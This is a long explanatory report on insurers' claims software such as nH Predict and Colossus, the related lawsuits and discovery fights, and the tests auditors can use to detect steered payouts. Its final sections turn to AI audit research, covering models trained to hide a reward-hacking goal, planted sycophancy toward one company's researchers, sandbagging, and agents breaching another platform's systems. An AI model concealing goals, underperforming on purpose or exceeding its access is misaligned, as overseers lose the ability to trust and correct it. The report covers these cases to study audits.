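The subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The staff focused on prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether to cover care before it begins. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 percent of requests for care in facilities after a hospital stay. The rate rose to 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

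The denial rate rose most steeply for skilled nursing facilities, from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022. The subcommittee found no sign that Medicare Advantage members needed less of this care than before. The ninefold increase therefore suggests that UnitedHealthcare changed how it reviewed requests, though hospitals may also have sent more requests that did not meet the rules.

These figures are weaker evidence about nH Predict because they count requests for admission, while a target for length of stay would affect patients already in a facility. The 22.7 percent rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth never used the program. It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing nursing facility requests for UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee called 2022 the first full year of this work, but the company says it began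 in 2019. These accounts could both be true if naviHealth took over the work in stages.

UnitedHealthcare was testing other tools in the same period. According to minutes from 2021, one of them had led to more denials in a trial, and the company attributed the increase to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The subcommittee called the denial data troubling whether the cause was "predictive technology or human discretion", so it did not claim to have separated their effects.

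The report also describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019. nH Predict had projected 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. The timing closely matches the projection, but this is only one case. It probably involved another insurer, because it predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare according to the company's own dates.

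### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. For example, knowing the likely date gives them time to arrange home care or order safety equipment. Two naviHealth managers supported this account in sworn declarations.

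About 1,500 nurses and therapists, called care coordinators, review patients already in facilities. They can approve more care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't determine that a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, decides by applying Medicare's criteria. The company says these physicians do not rely on nH Predict.

Even if a physician decides every case, the prediction can still be used as a target, because coordinators choose which patients the physicians review. Coordinators under pressure to keep stays near 18 days could refer everyone still there on day 18. Patients who still needed care would keep their coverage if the physicians judged each case correctly, but if the physicians usually went along with the referral, the result would be close to the 20 percent cut in the example. Data on how often physicians extended coverage for referred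 patients would help show which happened.

UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use the prediction to help decide when to review a patient, though it says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. Using the prediction this way could affect coverage even if nobody treats it as a target. Suppose a patient needs 34 days of care and has reviews on days 18, 25 and 32. If each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage, the patient has about a 27 percent chance of losing it too soon. A shorter prediction could lead to earlier reviews and more chances for a mistake.

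According to the declarations, until May 2023 staff normally ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing facility admission to a physician. Only physicians could deny those requests, so naviHealth was producing predictions for the cases that might end in denial. This makes it harder to describe the program as purely a planning aid, though it does not show that the physicians relied on the predictions.

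### What reversed appeals can measure

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that his representatives filed appeals and that the company did not cover his later care.

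News reports often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate." The plaintiffs based that figure on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, but they also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If that means 0.2 percent of those denied care, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, which could all be right or all be wrong, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The figure also leaves out every patient whose care the insurer approved, and it doesn't measure how far off the predictions were.

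Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of all patients who are denied. They may have relatives who can spend days on the phone, or stronger cases, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all, which could make the rate too low.

Better data exist for admission requests. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests from June 2024 at 19 companies that covered about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to the clinicians' association PALTmed (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that the insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their providers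 appealed 18 percent of those denials, and 95 percent of the appeals succeeded.

Out of 10,000 requests, that would be 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of the denials were wrong. This minimum is much more useful than the one from the complaint's figures because far more people appealed. The maximum is still 99 percent.

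A reversal may not always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that an insurer might reverse a denial to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, because losing there can lower its plan's quality rating. Still, a 95 percent reversal rate is a serious warning about the first decisions, because an insurer that believed most of its denials were sound would have little reason to reverse nearly all of those that patients contested.

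An insurer could also improve its appeal figures without making better decisions. According to the Senate subcommittee, a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The company could use such predictions to correct bad denials early. It could also approve care for people likely to appeal and keep denying it to those unlikely to, which would reduce reversals without correcting the other mistakes. The subcommittee did not report that UnitedHealthcare had used the predictions in either way. To find the error rate for all denials, independent physicians would have to review a random sample that included cases nobody had appealed.

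### The claims that survived

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

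UnitedHealth could therefore lose if the plaintiffs show that nH Predict took the place of the promised staff, or win if physicians really made the decisions. The court does not have to decide whether the program was accurate or how much care anyone needed. State Farm's policyholders in Washington similarly won without showing that its negotiation adjustment was inaccurate.

The plaintiffs' main theory of damages is that members paid for review by people and received something less valuable (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On this theory, everyone who bought the same plan overpaid by the same amount, whatever their medical needs, so the court might not need the individual valuations that defeated many of the car owners' class actions. But the proposed class includes only members who lost benefits because of nH Predict, so UnitedHealth could still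 argue that the court must examine each denial to find out whether the program caused it.

### What UnitedHealth must hand over

UnitedHealth asked the court to begin with discovery on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and planned to then seek a ruling in its favour. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 because the facts about those patients overlapped too much with those about the proposed class.

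The two sides continued to disagree about what the company had to produce. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9, Elkins required UnitedHealth to provide:

- its policies and training for nursing facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict;
- documents about how the program works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
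- documents from the purchase of naviHealth about care after hospital stays and any savings the company expected;
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care;
- reviews of nH Predict by the company's internal AI Review Board, and documents from government investigations of its use;
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

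The staff records are the most likely to show whether a target existed. UnitedHealth had offered its criteria for evaluating medical directors and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. It objected to providing the coordinators' performance measures because coordinators cannot deny care. But a target could influence which patients they refer, and Allstate's settlement with regulators had banned tying adjusters' rewards to the Colossus value.

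Elkins did not require the company to produce the program's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. Without them, it is harder for the plaintiffs to test whether the predicted stays were too short. The plaintiffs have less need of them to show that managers told staff to follow the predictions, because evidence of that would appear in instructions and performance reviews.

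The court extended the deadline for these documents to April 29, 2026, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would undercut prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had waited too long. On September 1, Elkins allowed the defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). When UnitedHealth filed its new answer on September 4, the court had not certified a class or decided whether nH Predict had replaced the promised medical staff.

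## Who gets to see the settings

In the UnitedHealth case, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over staff performance measures but not nH Predict's data or source code. The public may never see what the plaintiffs' lawyers learn from those records. Evidence about other claim systems has come out in several ways, with different limits on who could see it:

| Case | How outsiders got the evidence | What they got | Who could see it |
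|---|---|---|---|
| Hensley, 2005–2009 | Discovery | Millions of pages from insurers and CSC | The lawyers, plus the public for excerpts the court released |
| Florida and Allstate, 2008 | Subpoenas and a threat to block new business | McKinsey's papers | The public |
| Ingenix, 2008–2009 | New York Attorney General's investigation | More than a million doctors' bills | Investigators, who published a comparison |
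| Multistate examination of Allstate, 2009–2010 | Examination powers | Over a million pages and data on nearly two million claims | Regulators and their contractor |
| State Farm in Washington | Discovery | A one-page list of negotiation percentages | The lawyers and the court, which sealed it |

The Allstate examiners had the most data about an insurer's payments but published only two percentages from it. The medical records in claim files are a good reason to keep the files private, but the examiners could have published each region's payment rate without naming any patients, as New York did with percentiles from doctors' bills.

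### Florida's subpoenas and the Allstate agreement

Allstate refused to obey Florida's subpoenas for the McKinsey papers. The state then threatened to suspend it from writing new car insurance there, according to Romano and Hunter, and Allstate released them. A claimant's lawyer can't make that threat. A judge can fine a company that withholds documents, but an insurer might prefer the fine if the documents could support thousands of other claims. A ban on new business costs the insurer more every week. However, regulators can use this power only to demand papers they know or suspect exist.

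The 2010 agreement with Allstate kept the evidence much more private. The Consumer Federation of America complained that the agreement restricted distribution of the examination findings and made other states return Allstate's materials to Illinois, the company's home state. A state that later received complaints about Colossus would presumably have had to request the records again. The agreement also required Allstate alone to tell claimants about the program, although the federation listed 23 other insurers that used it.

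### The Alabama dispute over State Farm's claim manuals

James and Krystina Foor say a storm damaged their roof in Union Springs, Alabama, in January 2024. Their contractor estimated the repairs at $9,112.02, and State Farm offered $4,059.10. They sued a year later, alleging that the company had a program to reduce roof payouts regardless of a claim's merits. Their lawyers want State Farm's claim manuals, not software settings, but a request for tuning records would raise similar questions.

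State Farm agreed to produce some of this material under a protective order:

- relevant parts of its Operation Guides, which cover matters such as choosing engineers and other experts;
- its Standard Claim Processes, the procedures that staff follow when adjusting claims;
- its Jurisdictional References, which give staff information about each state's law.

The two sides disagreed about who else could see these documents. In October 2025, the trial judge let the Foors' lawyers use them in their other bad faith cases against State Farm over roofs. State Farm asked the Alabama Supreme Court to remove that permission.

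On August 14, 2026, the court allowed sharing but narrowed it in *Ex parte State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (Mendheim, 2026). The lawyers may use the documents in at most eight other cases, which the trial judge must list. Everyone who receives the documents must first sign an agreement to follow the protective order and accept the trial court's authority to enforce it. They must also return or destroy the documents after their own case ends.

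Claims Journal's headline, *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (2026), overstates the ruling. The court did not decide whether the manuals are trade secrets or which documents State Farm must produce. In November 2025, the trial judge had separately ordered the company to produce a much wider set of nationwide records. The Supreme Court rejected State Farm's challenge to that order as premature, so the dispute over how much it must produce may return.

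Under the protective order, State Farm can label any document confidential. If the Foors object, the company has 20 days to ask the judge for a ruling and must prove that the document deserves protection. If it doesn't ask in time, the document loses its protection. A company that claims a trade secret in Alabama must also show that disclosure would harm it. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and necessary to the lawsuit, and the judge weighs that need against the harm.

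### Whether the manuals are trade secrets

In *Amended Petition for Writ of Mandamus*, Powell, Rawls and Jones (2025) argued on State Farm's behalf that the company had spent decades developing its procedures. A State Farm consultant called some of the guides a "blueprint" for hiring experts, using internal tools and taking a claim through to resolution. Competitors who obtained the guides could copy the procedures for free and take some of State Farm's business.

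In *Brief of the Respondents*, Johnstone and Crow (2026) replied for the Foors that much of the material comes from public sources. A State Farm employee had testified in another case that staff use the Jurisdictional Reference to look up things like a state's negligence standard. The consultant's own statement indicated that parts of the Operation Guide were not confidential, yet State Farm had produced none of the guide. Johnstone and Crow also questioned why a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, would want to keep its claim procedures secret. That point is weak because a mutual insurer still competes for customers, but a summary of state law is hardly a trade secret.

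The guides on choosing experts are a harder case. A rival might save money by copying them. They could also be strong evidence of steering if, for example, they included instructions to hire engineers who seldom find hail damage. Nobody has shown that they do, and the Foors can't find out without reading them.

Giving the guides to policyholders' lawyers is unlikely to help a rival, because the order forbids passing them to competing insurers. Mendheim cited a 2014 law review article by Dustin Benham, who wrote that leaks to competitors under such orders were "virtually nonexistent". Benham could know only about leaks that somebody had noticed, but State Farm did not explain how a leak would happen in this case.

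Another concern is that a lawyer who knew how much each Colossus code added to a claim could encourage clients to seek the diagnoses and treatment that paid most, much as adjusters learned to get around the program. This risk would be smaller for settings that the insurer has since replaced, which are the ones an auditor needs to look for past underpayment.

### What sharing adds

One low offer is weak evidence of a company-wide program. State Farm offered the Foors less than half of their contractor's estimate, but the contractor may have estimated too high. Because the same manuals are available in nine cases, the lawyers can check whether adjusters followed the same instruction each time. They still can't estimate how common underpayment is, because all nine cases involve policyholders unhappy enough to sue.

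Sharing also saves time. The Foors' lawyers spent April to September 2025 trying to negotiate a protective order, and the Supreme Court case took another eight months, in a dispute over about $5,000. Few lawyers could afford to bring such cases if they had to repeat this each time. United Policyholders' *Ex parte State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2026) similarly argues that sharing helps offset insurers' greater resources.

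Six of the nine justices accepted some sharing of confidential documents. Justice Parker disagreed because he read the rules of procedure as governing one lawsuit at a time. He thought a judge should not let people outside a case use a company's confidential documents unless the case itself requires it. Justice Cook voted to allow the sharing but wrote that sharing provisions "should be rarely used and tightly controlled", and that the trial judge could also have refused.

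Other courts may well refuse to allow such sharing. Federal judges rejected broader sharing provisions in two of the eight related cases, and they can still decide how the parties use the Foor documents in those cases. A similar dispute was pending in Oklahoma's Supreme Court in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *State Farm Fire and Casualty Co. v. Virgin* (2026).

The Alabama order also lets the Foors' lawyers give the documents to any government agency that oversees the type of insurance involved. They must give State Farm ten days' notice so that it can ask the agency to keep the documents confidential. State Farm warned that open-records requests could make the documents public. Mendheim replied that the company's own draft had allowed disclosure to government agencies.

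Cook read State Farm's draft as covering only Alabama agencies, and could not imagine an argument for giving the company's trade secrets to New York's insurance department. But if State Farm uses the same manual in both states, evidence of underpayment in Alabama would be a good reason to inspect claims in New York. Regulators there could examine thousands of claims, far more than the nine cases the Foors' lawyers have.

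### A rate survey that State Farm did not produce

An insurer may also defend a payment with data it hasn't disclosed. A New York body shop sued State Farm for breach of contract over a $6,500 shortfall on a collision repair. State Farm said it had paid the prevailing rate but never produced the survey behind that figure (Santiago, 2026, *State Farm's missing rate survey revives body shop's $6,500 underpayment claim*). An appeals court reversed the dismissal of the shop's claim in a decision reported in September 2026.

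The survey may be accurate, so the shop still has to prove that State Farm paid too little. But a survey's result depends on which shops the insurer asks. Suppose an area has ten body shops. Six charge $70 an hour, and four charge $50 because an insurer sends them customers. The average is $62, but if the insurer surveys only the four cheaper shops, it will report a prevailing rate of $50. On a repair that takes 100 hours, it would pay $1,200 less than at the average rate. Anyone who had the list of surveyed shops could find the problem with a few phone calls.

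If other courts take the same approach, an insurer that wants to rely on secret data will have to produce it or risk a trial. An insurer faces this choice only when it needs the data for its defence. In *Kosierowski*, Allstate defended its offer by citing the adjuster's own judgment, so it did not have to show that Colossus's settings were accurate.

### Why vendors can fall outside regulators' reach

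State insurance departments can examine insurers because they license them. A company that supplies claims software or data doesn't sell insurance, so it may not need a licence. Regulators can ask the insurer about the product, but the insurer may not have the data behind it. Reverse engineering a vendor's method is expensive, as State Farm's policyholders found in Arkansas.

The vendor and the insurer can also each say that the other is responsible, as happened with Colossus and Autosource.

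The Consumer Federation of America had urged regulating vendors directly. One proposal for doing so is to license them as advisory organisations. State laws already use this category for bodies that pool insurers' data to help them set premiums, such as the Insurance Services Office, which also sold the injury program Claims Outcome Advisor. States can examine advisory organisations directly, but they would probably have to extend the category to cover claims.

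Licensing would be most useful where the vendor makes the important choices. By examining J.D. Power, regulators could have found that it was discarding full-price sales, which affected Progressive's customers in many states. They could also have found that Ingenix was deleting medical bills. Examining CSC would have revealed less about actual payouts, since each insurer chose its own dollar values, but regulators could have read CSC's advice on tuning for savings.

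A licence could also make a flawed product harder to challenge, because insurers could cite the licence in their defence, as Progressive did with New York's approval of Mitchell's software.

The NAIC has also been working on oversight of third-party data and models. Respan (2026), a technology company, reported in May that regulators were drafting a registry of vendors. A registry would help regulators find out who supplies these systems, but they would still need the power to inspect the vendors' data.

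### What regulators can ask for now

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of artificial intelligence. Each state decides whether to issue it, and about 24 had done so by 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. The bulletin asks insurers to keep a written program for managing these systems, including those that help decide claims, and lists records that regulators may request. It also encourages insurers to seek contracts that let them audit vendors and require vendors to cooperate with regulators.

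The NAIC then developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for examiners. Twelve states began testing it on March 2, 2026, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026). They include Florida and Iowa, two of the four states that led the Allstate examination, but not the other two, Illinois and New York.

Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) describes the pilot. One exhibit covers the data behind an insurer's models. Regulators can tailor the questions and follow up on the answers, and some insurers may be required to take part. States rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, so the public may learn no more than it did from the Allstate examination.

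Commissioner Humphreys explained at a meeting that the NAIC can't make states use the tool (minutes in NAIC, 2025). An insurers' association there opposed a model law on artificial intelligence and asked for further guidance instead.

States have used the tool in market conduct examinations, financial examinations and general inquiries, according to NAIC (2026). Financial examinations are poorly suited to finding underpayment because they check whether an insurer can meet its obligations, and low payouts make its finances look healthier.

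The pilot was due to end in September 2026. Coverager (2026) reported that a revised tool could come before the NAIC for adoption in November, but its adoption is unconfirmed. The NAIC was also extending the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

Rules about artificial intelligence may still not cover the simplest ways of adjusting valuations, since an insurer can cut Colossus's dollar values by 20 percent with a calculator. Washington's rules on wrecked cars avoid this problem because they apply to the deduction, whatever technology the insurer uses to calculate it.

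### Records of changes and accurate payouts

The model bulletin relies on states' existing laws against unfair claims practices and encourages insurers to test their systems for errors as well as bias. It also asks for documents on how insurers develop, use and test their models, but it does not specifically require a dated log of every change to a setting. Allstate's 2010 tuning procedure was more specific, requiring staff to record the size of each change and archive the analysis. Examiners who use the evaluation tool could ask for a dated log, though it is unclear whether the tool's final version will require one.

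Suppose an insurer cuts the value of a Colossus point from $25 to $20 in March. A description of the current settings would list only the $20 value, so an examiner couldn't learn of the cut from it. A log of changes would show the cut and its date, and the examiner could ask who approved it and what data supported it.

A test for discrimination would miss this cut if the cut affected everyone equally. For example, if two groups of claimants had injuries worth $10,000 each and the insurer paid them all $8,000, the test would find no difference between the groups. An accuracy test could also miss the cut if it compared the program's recommendations only with what the insurer paid, as Allstate's tuning procedure did. Regulators would have to require an independent benchmark to find the missing $2,000.

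## Which tests detect which kind of steering

An independent benchmark could show that an insurer had paid $8,000 for an injury worth $10,000, but not why. The insurer might have dropped high settlements from its calibration data, lowered a dollar value, had adjusters record a milder injury, or pressed them to settle for less. Auditors can choose from at least six tests, most of which cover only some of these causes. In the table, "effect only" means that a test can detect the lower figures but cannot trace them to that cause.

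| Test | Calibration data | Parameters | Facts entered | Pressure on staff | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare payments with an outside benchmark | Effect only | Effect only | Effect only | Effect only | Independent values for a random sample of claims |
| Rerun closed claims under earlier settings | Effect only | Yes, if they changed | No | No | Archived settings and saved entries |
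| Rebuild the calibration with excluded data restored | Yes | Yes, if they depart from the data | No | No | The excluded records and the calculation method |
| Check entries against source records | No | No | Yes | No | Medical records, original bills and skilled reviewers |
| Read the change logs | If they list removed claims | Yes, if they changed | If they save revised entries | No | Complete, dated logs |
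| Read records of staff targets | No | No | If targets cover data entry | Yes | Performance reviews, bonus rules and instructions |

### What each test can miss

A benchmark comparison detects the most kinds of steering, provided the reviewers value each claim from the original records. If they relied on the adjuster's entries, they would repeat any errors in them and find nothing wrong. They also need to compare their values with the payments, because a comparison with the program's recommendations would not reveal any pressure on adjusters to settle for less.

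Rerunning closed claims under old and new settings isolates the effect of the change, because the injuries stay the same. If a neck injury is valued at $10,000 under last year's settings and $8,000 under this year's, the new settings caused the difference. But the test can't show which figure was right. It also can't detect values that were too low from the start, or that the insurer left unchanged while settlements rose.

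Some insurers have made similar comparisons. According to the Westfield notes quoted by Romano and Hunter, State Auto compared its Colossus settlements with what it would have paid otherwise, and gave supervisors a monthly savings report. CSC's consultants had a spreadsheet tool, the "Benefit Calculator", that calculated the total benefit and the average per claim for each region. An examiner could ask for such reports before building anything new. The people who prepared them may have wanted to show large savings, but the reports would show where the insurer thought payments had fallen most.

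To rebuild a calibration, an auditor restores the records that the analyst dropped and repeats the calculation. This test would have caught J.D. Power's exclusion of full-price sales. However, the vendor may never have had the missing records, for example if the insurer trimmed its data before sending them. Restoring records also can't correct for earlier steering that lowered the settlements themselves.

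A reviewer needs medical knowledge to check what adjusters enter. Romano and Hunter describe an adjuster who reads a scan report of a herniated disc in the neck, finds no mention that the disc is compressing the spine, and enters a less serious soft tissue injury. The reviewer also needs the original medical bills, because some insurers run them through repricing software and enter the reduced total. Insurers can configure Colossus to save every revision of its report on a claim. Romano and Hunter want regulators to require this setting and to look for cases where another employee told the adjuster to change an entry.

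A change log needs to cover the boundaries of tuning regions as well as dollar values. The tuning procedure in the Idaho Department of Insurance's order lets Allstate's head office create and merge these regions. Suppose one region has 100 claims that settle for $12,000 on average, and its neighbour has 300 similar claims that settle for $8,000. If Allstate merged the two and retuned to their joint average of $9,000, values in the first region would fall by 25 percent. The procedure provides for merging only where payments are similar, but an auditor could not check this if the log left out boundary changes.

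Staff records can reveal pressure that leaves no trace in the software. At a Colossus user seminar, Westfield's representative noted that Ohio Casualty had "Colossus goals tied to compensation". Romano and Hunter also consider it a warning sign if adjusters need a superior to approve the Colossus report before they make an offer. These records are most useful when the system's output is accurate but managers use it as a limit, as UnitedHealth's managers allegedly did with nH Predict. But they omit spoken instructions, and a written target does not prove that staff met it.

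The tests are more useful together. Suppose medical records support 400 severity points at $25 a point, or $10,000. The adjuster enters 360 points, the program uses $20 a point, and staff settle for 95 percent of the result, so the claimant receives $6,840. A benchmark shows the $3,160 shortfall. Correcting the entry adds $760, restoring the $25 value per point adds $1,900, and the remaining $500 comes from settling below the recommendation. Making the corrections in a different order would change these amounts somewhat, but the dollar value would still be the largest cause.

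### Why agreement between recommendations and payments proves little

A payment rate close to 1.00, the goal of Allstate's tuning procedure, can conceal low values because the program influences the payments its values are compared with.

Suppose an injury has a fair value of $10,000, the insurer has tuned the top of the recommended range to $8,000, and adjusters settle at 95 percent of the top. At each retuning, the insurer sets the top equal to recent settlements to bring the payment rate back to 1.00:

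| Stage | Top of range | Average settlement | Payment rate | Shortfall from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retuning | $8,000 | $7,600 | 0.95 | $2,400 |
| After first retuning | $7,600 | $7,220 | 0.95 | $2,780 |
| After second retuning | $7,220 | $6,859 | 0.95 | $3,141 |

The measured rate is 0.95 every time, so each analysis seems to show that the program is slightly generous. After ten rounds the top of the range would fall to about $4,790. The rate would also be 0.95 if the program had started at the correct $10,000, so it can't be used to tell a fair starting point from a low one. If adjusters settled at 99 percent of the top, Allstate's procedure would normally leave the $8,000 unchanged, because it permits a rate of 0.99.

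The way Allstate calculates the rate can hide further differences. It divides the total paid on a group of claims by the total recommended, so large claims count for more. Suppose the program recommends $5,000 for each of nine claims and $55,000 for a tenth, and Allstate pays $4,000 on each of the nine and $64,000 on the tenth. Both totals are $100,000 and the rate is 1.00, although nine of the ten people received 20 percent less than recommended. Calculating the rate separately for small and large claims would reveal this.

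Medical researchers have studied a similar problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a prediction model can harm patients and still look accurate once doctors use it. In its hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it die sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

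Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a helpful model can become less accurate, because treating high-risk patients prevents some of the outcomes it predicted. Similarly, if experienced staff often overrode a claims program set to value claims too low, payments would match its recommendations less closely and claimants would be better off.

Adjusters can also inflate the program's output by learning which answers raise it, as the ISO paper described. In the retuning example, they would have to raise severity scores by about 5.3 percent in each round to cancel the next reduction. If they raised the scores by 25 percent at the start, the $8,000 recommendation would become $10,000 and the average settlement would be $9,500. The payment rate would still be 0.95. An auditor who corrected the inflated scores but left the dollar values alone would cut the average settlement to $7,600, so auditors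 need to check both before changing either.

### Bias, intent and individual loss

An audit might find that a system is biased, that someone intended to bias it, or that a particular person lost money. Any of these can be true without the others, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

For example, an insurer might forget to update its dollar values while settlements elsewhere rise by 25 percent. Its recommendations would then be 20 percent too low, although nobody meant to cut them. At another company, a manager might order a 20 percent cut in a memo, and adjusters might cancel it by raising severity scores. The memo would prove an intention to pay less, but the average payment would not change. At a third, an adjuster might pick the wrong injury code by mistake and cost one claimant $4,000, although the company's errors average out over thousands of claims.

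The Allstate examiners and their critics both treated evidence about intent as evidence about bias. As far as the public record shows, the examiners looked mainly for signs of intent but reported a conclusion about bias. National Underwriter (2010) described Allstate's use of Colossus as "cleared" in its headline, although the regulators had made no finding about any individual claim. The Consumer Federation of America erred in the other direction by treating documents about wanting savings as proof of widespread underpayment.

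Comparing the software's values with independent valuations of a random sample of claims can measure bias. Logs and staff records are better evidence of intent, especially if they show who approved a change and why. To establish one person's loss, someone has to value that person's claim, because a formula that is too low on average can still produce a high enough value for some people. Rerunning the claim under earlier settings gives an exact dollar difference, but this equals the loss only if the earlier settings were right.

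Establishing all three is often unnecessary. A regulator could order an insurer to recalibrate a biased program without proving a motive or identifying everyone who lost money. Repaying those people accurately would take much more work.

### Experiments with planted flaws

The insurance cases can't show how reliable these tests are, because nobody knows for certain which systems were biased. AI researchers can plant a flaw in a system and see whether auditors find it.

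In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded.

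This supports giving auditors more than the ability to ask questions. But the unsuccessful team lacked both the parameters and the training data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. Skill or luck could also explain the result, since there was only one such team.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator made up to ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best query tools. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

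One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through conversation, but found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model after gaining a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. Some of those imaginary users worked for Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue. Insurance auditors could face a similar problem if an insurer valued claims lower only when the claimant had no lawyer, because test claims submitted by lawyers would look fine.

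Auditors can also report flaws that aren't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examining a model with no planted trait still reported one about half the time. Its false findings were mostly vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. An investigator who expects to find steering could similarly read too much into an ordinary sales slide about "savings".

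*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately performed badly. It notes that ten models and a single team of auditors were too few to estimate how often the methods would work. It also cautions that finding a flaw after learning which models have one is weak evidence that the method would have found it without that knowledge. The same caution applies when an insurance expert tests a method only on claims that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected.

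### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors with query-only, or "black-box", access can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this access is inadequate because auditors can't try every input or study the system's parts separately. The paper distinguishes it from "white-box" access to a system's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to its documents, data, code and internal test results.

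Most of the revealing evidence in the insurance cases came from outside the software. An auditor who could only query Colossus might enter the same injury for two regions and compare the values. The comparison would not show that an insurer had chosen a savings target or left out jury verdicts. Evidence of those choices appeared in manuals, memos and interviews.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small prediction programs. Additional queries and computing power helped more than access to a program's internals in measuring the difference between its average predictions for two groups. New York's investigators likewise needed doctors' bills, but not Ingenix's code, to show that Ingenix's rates were too low.

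The results were different when the simulated developer sometimes answered dishonestly by substituting the program's response to another input. Auditors who saw only the predictions did no better than chance, with a detection score of 0.50 on a scale where 1.00 is perfect. Access to the program's raw scores and internal calculations raised the average detection score to roughly 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

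Auditors of real AI systems often get less access than these experiments assume. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers did the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That guarantee is an advantage over relying on a company's description, but it holds only if the company gives auditors the same answers as everyone else.

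### Companies that behave differently under audit

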